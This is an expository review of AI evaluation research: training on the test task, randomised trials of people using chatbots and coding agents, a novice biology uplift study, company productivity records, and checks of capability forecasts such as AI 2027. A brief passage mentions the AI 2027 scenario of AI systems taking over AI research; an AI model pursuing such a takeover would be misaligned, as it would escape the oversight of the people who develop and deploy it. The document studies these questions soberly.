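The ImageNet competitors all learned from the same pictures, whereas each developer of a language model chooses its own training text. Some add question-and-answer exercises to pretraining, and others pick the mixture of text that produces the best scores on popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the developer to have seen any of the test's items. They don't consider it cheating, but it gives some models more training on the tested task than others.

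To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models (models without post-training), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The researchers then trained all the models further on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

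| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models' lead after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice, compared with older models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups after further equal practice | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The last two rows are a controlled experiment. Giving practice to only one group created an advantage about as large as that of the newer models, and training both groups further removed it. Practice therefore probably explains most of the apparent progress. After the adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy available for each amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

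The word "apparent" fits MMLU better than GSM8K. Practice with the multiple-choice format teaches a model little that is useful outside an exam, whereas practice in mathematics may teach it skills that customers can use, regardless of when it learned them. But the GSM8K result does undermine the idea that newer models learned more efficiently from the same compute.

Practice also made emergence appear at lower compute. Without it, MMLU scores among the older models stayed near the guessing level until about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a twenty-third of the compute. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance before practice and 95% after. Switching to the Brier score didn't remove the jump on MMLU. Apparently, the smaller models knew some of the answers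 but couldn't handle the format, and some jumps show only when a model learns to handle it.

### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who lived at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal for everyone. The researchers similarly propose that evaluators give every model the same practice before the test, since nobody can detect or prevent training on the test task.

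Zhang and colleagues tried this on a larger scale, with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 models. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Before fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically ranked about 76% of pairs the same way. After fine-tuning it was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average τ for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions whose rankings had differed from those of nearly every other benchmark, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

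Preparation also restored the link between loss and task scores. Models with lower perplexity after fine-tuning generally did better on the tasks. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning also predicted the scores afterwards. Patel and colleagues had found that loss on web text was a poor guide to ranking models from different families, but they had not prepared the models equally. The two findings are consistent if loss reflects how good a model could become at a task, and the score without preparation also reflects how much its developer has already trained it for that task.

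After preparation, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. This doesn't prove that only one ability matters, partly because the models varied widely in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning went wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Most of the remaining 24 are multiple-choice, and the agreement may be weaker on long agent tasks.

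The method is also hard to apply to those tasks. Zhang and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, and the Remote Labor Index has only 240 projects. Outsiders often can't fine-tune the leading commercial models, or can do so only in ways the developer permits. Zhang and colleagues accept that a company that will use a model as sold should test it as sold. Equal preparation before testing is more useful to a company choosing a model to fine-tune. It is also more useful to a safety tester assessing a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker could give the model the same training.

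## Trials with users and records of deployment

Most of the tests described so far grade what a model produces without a person's help. But a patient with a headache or a programmer with a deadline works with the model, and the result depends on what they tell it and what they do with its answer. To see where a good score gets lost, let B be a model's benchmark score, M its success rate when it attempts the user's real task alone, and P the success rate of people who do that task with its help. Then

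B − P = (B − M) + (M − P)

The difference B − M comes from the benchmark, whose items may be easier than the real task or test something else. The difference M − P arises when people use the model. Neither difference shows whether the model helps anyone. Researchers also need U, the success rate of people working without the model, because the benefit is P − U. This benefit can be zero even when B and M are close to 100%.

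### What random assignment adds

People who use AI usually differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups can give a misleading estimate of P − U. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where the earliest users of AI tools had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools. A simple comparison of users with non-users would include that earlier difference in the estimated effect of AI.

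In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the model. Any differences between the groups at the start are therefore due to chance, and the confidence interval shows how much chance could have distorted the result. Researchers can instead randomise tasks, so that each person does some with AI and some without. Differences in skill between people then largely cancel out, so a trial can work with few participants.

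Random assignment can't make an artificial task realistic or correct for people who refuse to take part. Trials also usually randomize access to AI, which can differ from actual use.

### Medical decisions with a chatbot

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each of them one or two of ten short medical cases. Participants imagined that they had the symptoms, chose a level of care on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written the cases and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

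The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, with odds of success 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If the chatbot users succeeded 34% of the time, the control group succeeded about 48% of the time. On the level of care, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%. The users' accuracy on this task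 was not significantly different from the control group's.

The conversations show two places where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Model | Names a relevant condition when working alone | Mentions one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of the drop in performance occurred because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models also responded inconsistently to similar messages. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

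Participants also dropped correct conditions when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The scoring rule probably exaggerates this loss a little, because it required only one correct condition and did not penalise wrong ones, which favours longer lists.

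For naming conditions, M − P is at least 60 points, so nearly all of the gap arises when people use the models. For the level of care, M − P is about 12 points, and the models' own error rate of 44% is the larger problem. Neither problem would have been visible from an exam score. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, models scored above 80% while their users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

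The researchers also tested GPT-4o as a substitute for human participants by having it play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they were a poor guide to which cases people would find hard. On cases where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real users of the same model scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. Scores for naming conditions showed no relation between the two groups. These estimates are rough because there were only ten cases per model, but they don't support replacing people with simulations.

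The participants were healthy volunteers paid £2.25 each, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully. The control group could also use the health service's website, which is a good free alternative. The trial therefore shows that these chatbots didn't improve on what people in Britain already had, which would have been harder than improving on no information.

### Experienced developers in their own projects

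For METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 expert programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, at about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

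The outcome was the relative change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast an S of −24%, a saving of about a quarter of their time. Economists forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The measured S was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers were slower with AI. The ratio of average times gave +34%. Judging by the forecasts made before the coin flip, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the +19% figure corrects for this.

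After the trial, the same developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This misjudgment matters because companies often measure the benefit of AI by asking employees. It also helps to explain the slowdown, since the developers were free not to use AI and would rarely have lost time if they had judged perfectly when it would slow them down. Some may have accepted slower work because it took less effort. Some also said the experiment led them to use AI more than usual, but they slowed down about as much as the rest.

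Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including this over-optimism. The others were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, the unreliability of the AI's output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and checking and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time. The trial was too small to establish how much each factor contributed.

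The developers' familiarity with their code is enough to reconcile the slowdown with METR's time horizons, which are based on the time a newcomer to the project would need. A developer who has known the code for five years may finish the same task in less time than it takes to explain it to a model. METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown as proof that AI tools were useless in general, although it had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

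Part of the gap also arose because benchmarks check only some of what a developer needs. In a preliminary test on tasks from several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core function right, but they left out documentation or tests, or broke the style rules. Their work would have passed an automatic test, but the developer still had to finish it.

### The tasks that developers held back

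METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported these changes in working time:

| Developers | Change with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
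| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it, but both new intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20.

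For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, so the measured saving is only 8%. The coin flip still assigns those six tasks fairly, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

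METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to manual work. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

METR concludes that the true time saving was probably larger than the measured one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) restates this as the claim that recent models "cause material acceleration". The claim may well be right, but it relies more on what developers told METR than on the randomised comparison, which couldn't rule out a small slowdown in either group.

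Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but they depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both can be true, because AI makes it easy to build things that nobody would have spent a day on before, such as an interactive chart. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

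### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers of AI models worry that their systems could help untrained people do dangerous work in biology, and they have mostly tested this with written questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested it in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks, and assessors who didn't know each participant's group judged the results.

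The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is weak evidence in either direction, because so few people succeeded. Even if the models had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size.

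The other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant in the full sample. They also got further before they failed, and a larger share of them completed the step in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The estimate makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the chance of success.

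Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding exercises with or without language models. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The one exception was a long-form test, on which the two groups did about equally well.

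Novices in the written study often scored close to or above the models alone, whereas people in the medical trial scored far below them. For laboratory work, much of the gap therefore seems to come from the benchmark, because written questions don't test manual skill or weeks of persistence. Some of it also came from how participants used the models, since they had trouble getting accurate answers on the harder tasks. M has no value in the laboratory trial because a chatbot can't do laboratory work alone, so the trial can't show exactly how much each cause contributed. The two studies also had different participants, so the comparison between them isn't controlled.

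Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think that the models helped them less, while those without came to think that models would have helped them more. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

### A company that ordered twice the output

Trials are small and last for weeks. Records of ordinary work can cover thousands of people for years, but they lack random assignment. The company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per person within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the last month, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted before the order.

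To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 after adopting AI, while a colleague without it goes from 20 to 24 in the same months, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, or a factor of 1.25. In simplified form, the fitted equation is

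log y = a + g + β₁·A + β₂·log(1 + K)

y is a developer's number of pull requests in a month, a is that developer's usual level, and g is the change that month common to all developers. A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, and K is the number of lines AI had written for them by the end of the previous month. The estimate of β₁ was 0.11, so starting to use AI raised output by about 12%. At the level of use the company had reached by April 2026, the two AI terms added up to 0.38, which corresponds to a 46% increase in output (e^0.38 ≈ 1.46).

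The equation can't separate the causes of the shared term g, which includes both the pressure of the target and any benefit of AI that reached everybody at once, such as better models or automatic code review. He and colleagues therefore give only a range for AI's contribution, from a factor of about 1.5 if AI caused none of g's rise to 2.09 if it caused all of it. Even the lower figure depends on the method. Their estimates of the average effect of adopting AI, without the term for accumulated use, ranged from about 14% to 42%.

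Accumulated use is just as hard to interpret. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more. The researchers also looked for an extra gain among AI users after each of three model releases and found none. This doesn't rule out that the new models were better, because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, too few for a precise comparison, and the records don't show which model anyone used.

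The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so there is little sign that people split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The effect was a clear 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced people worked on old and complex code.

The target excluded the work of checking the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic review grew to cover 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that obvious faults didn't become more common, but a reversal rate doesn't measure whether code that works today will be hard to maintain in two years.

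### From code written to software used

More accepted changes don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The combined effect of all three generations shrinks at each step from code to product:

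| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The figure for releases doesn't include any effect of autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate that effect because those agents can't release software directly.

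Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the work that people still do, such as reviewing and testing. In their model, each stage combines the output X of the previous stage with human effort H. A simplified version with equal weights is

Y = (½·X^ρ + ½·H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the output of the stage and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which corresponds to a ρ of −3. Start with X and H both at 1 and keep human effort fixed. Doubling X then raises Y by 21%, and an unlimited supply of X raises it by only 26%. A benchmark that measures how well a model writes code could show enormous progress while the number of finished products hardly changed.

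The researchers also examined four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, by amounts that varied widely between marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use.

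Matching with the previous year avoids comparing AI users with people who secretly use AI, but the estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed during that year. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI. They also found that developers' activity before adoption had followed the same trend as that of their matches. Neither check can rule out that people adopt a new tool just as they begin an ambitious project.

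Company records point to the same bottleneck. In data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*) found that gains in coding only partly translated into more software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes also waited longer for approval but didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the bottleneck may have different causes in different firms.

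### Old models and newer trials

Recruiting people, waiting for them to finish and analysing the results takes months, and developers release new models in the meantime. The medical trial collected its data between August and October 2024 and was published in February 2026. The laboratory trial was published half a year after its last session. METR adds that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because somebody has to pay for the extra hours the work takes without AI.

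This delay weakens some conclusions more than others. The 34.5% from the medical trial is too old to use as an estimate of how people do with a chatbot in December 2026. The finding that exam scores failed to predict users' results is likely to last longer, because people will still forget to mention symptoms however much the model knows. But it could also stop holding if models reliably asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, which would close much of the gap between exam scores and users' results without any more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound and leave open whether better models will narrow the gap or widen it.

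Part of the delay could be avoided, because running a new model alone on the ten medical cases would update M in very little time. Updating P requires new participants, since the simulated patients were too unlike real ones to replace them.

Users' skill with AI also changes over time. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers at a company tried coding agents on two days. The agents did worse than in the researchers' earlier, more benchmark-like study, and they matched or beat work without AI on both days in only one task, a repetitive one. The engineers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the gap in code quality and readability narrowed by the second day. A trial that gives a new model to new users may therefore underestimate what the same people will achieve after a few months, as the 12% initial gain at He's company also suggests.

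The newest trial gave every participant AI, which avoided the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

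This is direct evidence that people can turn a newer model's greater ability into better results, at least on the pilot's single task. Running time is easy to measure, as it is in many benchmarks. The pilot also has no group without AI, so it measures the difference between two models but not P − U. For a developer who would refuse to work without AI, the difference between models may be the more useful number.

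## Forecasts checked against later results

Trials describe existing models, often ones that developers have since replaced, so a company that must prepare safeguards for next year's model needs a forecast. The strictest test of a forecasting method is a prediction written down before the result existed, because an analyst who has seen the data can choose a curve that fits it. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 was such a prediction, but it relied on the company's private training runs. Outsiders have to work from public scores and release dates.

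### Six ways to forecast an agent's score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict the best benchmark score that any model will have reached by a given date. Two of them predict the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. That measure is either PC-1, the first principal component of models' benchmark results, or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer.

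For the route from release date through Elo, the calculation is

R = a + b·t

s = σ(c·R + d)

Here t is the release date, R is the rating, s is the benchmark score, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index. The constants a, b, c and d come from past data. The researchers fitted the straight line only to models that were the best available when they came out, but fitted the S-curve to all models.

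To test the methods on past data, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors on six benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
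| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

PC-1 did best, but it requires a full set of benchmark results for every model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used Elo, which was public for nearly all leading models. They forecast from release date because most companies no longer publish training compute. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

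They then made such forecasts for three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions), and RE-Bench (seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research). On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1, so a model that beats the expert's solution scores above 1.

For the first two, they made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast assumes their own simple scaffold, with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The high forecast uses the best public results, and the same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's scores for eight models, obtained with little elicitation effort.

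Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2024 and 2025, which allow a comparison with the high-elicitation forecasts and the single RE-Bench forecast:

| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Forecast for January 2026 | End of 2025 | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
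| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 |

All three forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, which would have missed by 9.2 points, 47 points and 0.52. The advantage was small on RE-Bench, where the forecast rise was 0.12 and the actual rise was 0.52. The other two forecasts had a root-mean-square error of about 12 percentage points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 that the backtest suggested.

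The low-elicitation forecasts were 54% for SWE-bench Verified and 55% for Cybench, both about 27 points below the best scores. That gap doesn't make the forecasts wrong, because they assumed a simple scaffold. Checking them would require running a model from January 2026 with the same scaffold.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach particular scores. With high elicitation, they expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, so this forecast was at most about three months early. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, and a model reached it about a year earlier. That was within their interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but the interval was so wide that it would have been right even if progress had nearly stopped.

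People did about as well as the curves on two of the three benchmarks. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the scores for the end of 2025, some of them before the year began. Their median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified, 62% for Cybench and 1.1 for RE-Bench. The first two were close to the forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues and wrong in the same direction. The RE-Bench median was almost exactly right. The more optimistic respondents argued that developers would optimise for tasks like those in RE-Bench and that reasoning models were well suited to them, which a curve fitted to eight older results could not reflect.

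### The time horizon at the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised her estimate a little above that because recent progress might have been faster.

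Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

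By November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to The Information, which Faisal cites. This shows that the long-run trend was too slow, but it is too imprecise to show whether the January or March forecast was better. If a working week is 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March guess was too high by a factor of 2.5, so the correction made the forecast worse. The year isn't over, though, and at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours would grow to about 52 by 31 December, which would make the March guess slightly closer. "About a week" is also a rounded figure from a news report, and METR measured the November horizons on a new set of tasks.

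METR's own first trend had the same fault. The estimates of the doubling time have changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2025 so far | About 135 days |
| January 2026, version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Latest trend | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 7 hours by November 2026, less than a fifth of a working week, while doubling every four months would have brought it to 32 hours, much closer to a full working week. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's main estimate at the time was seven. Their mistake makes the trend look steadier than it was. Growth remained exponential over the next two years,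 but it was faster than the rate fitted to the previous six years of data.

The August 2025 estimate in the table comes from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had seen good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps a horizon of 8 hours by August, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress had sped up by about half, which was less than Greenblatt expected but still faster than METR's original trend.

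Cotra also made ten predictions about what AI might achieve in 2026 and scored them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five areas, she had named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad, both 80% tasks. It had not organised a wedding for 100 guests, a 20% task. Cotra couldn't tell whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, because all the components seemed to exist but nobody had documented AI doing it.

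She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Her estimate therefore probably overstates how far AI is ahead of her expectations on ordinary work.

### AI 2027 and the benchmark that lagged

Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. At the end of the year, the best score was still 4 points below the prediction.

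The review gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. It puts overall progress at about 0.65. To get this figure, the reviewers averaged over categories of predictions, such as compute and revenue, because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute and they didn't want those to dominate. A plain average over the individual predictions gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84.

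Whether time horizons are growing as fast as forecast depends on which version of the forecast the reviewers use. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph the project originally shared, which contained an error. Because the same result can count as on schedule or a third too slow, forecasters have good reason to publish their formulas and numbers along with their charts.

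AI progress that is on schedule by METR's measure may also be behind schedule in real work. Naam calculated that the original scenario's task lengths, at 80% success, were 111 times those OpenAI reported from its internal work and 114 times Google's.

Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the forecasts. OpenAI's reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The survey's forecasters expected $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, and the total was $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But people who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified still underestimated revenue, so an accurate forecast of scores would not have been enough to predict revenue.

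The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the three staff members who shared their names did well in the survey, ranking 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Two of them made their worst forecasts on RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than occurred. Pimpale and colleagues expected far too little progress on the same benchmark.

After the slow results of 2025, new results moved the project's forecasts earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved one of his median forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That forecast is for when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The reasons for the change included METR's new task suite and results for three more models. Nobody can score the forecast yet, but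 a date that shifts by more than a year on so little new data is very uncertain.

### Where the errors came from

Some of the error on SWE-bench Verified may come from Pimpale and colleagues' assumption that scores could rise to 100%, since some items were faulty. A wrong ceiling mainly affects forecasts of high scores. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% then predicts 80% after another year and 94% after two. With a ceiling of 85%, it predicts 74% and 82%.

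Epoch AI doubted that faulty items explained the shortfall in 2025, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the items had errors, and 87% of the items had been solved by at least one model in its own runs. OpenAI's later audit found more faults than Epoch AI had estimated. Still, Fable 5's score of 95.0% shows that a model that may have seen the answers has a higher ceiling than one that hasn't, so a forecaster would have had to predict contamination as well as ability.

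Changes in training method affect the slope of these curves. Pimpale and colleagues fitted theirs almost entirely to models from a period when developers improved models mainly through larger pretraining runs. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were only beginning to appear, so the researchers warned that their forecasts might be too cautious.

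The effect of such a change is hard to judge even after the first results. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Survey respondents who answered before then gave a median forecast about 30% below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards gave a median about 10% above it. The overall median of 40% nearly matched the actual 40.7%, but only because it combined two groups that had erred in opposite directions.

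A new training method also doesn't speed up progress equally on all tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It finds no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models in a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a moderate acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The data don't show that the mathematics trend extends to legal advice or management.

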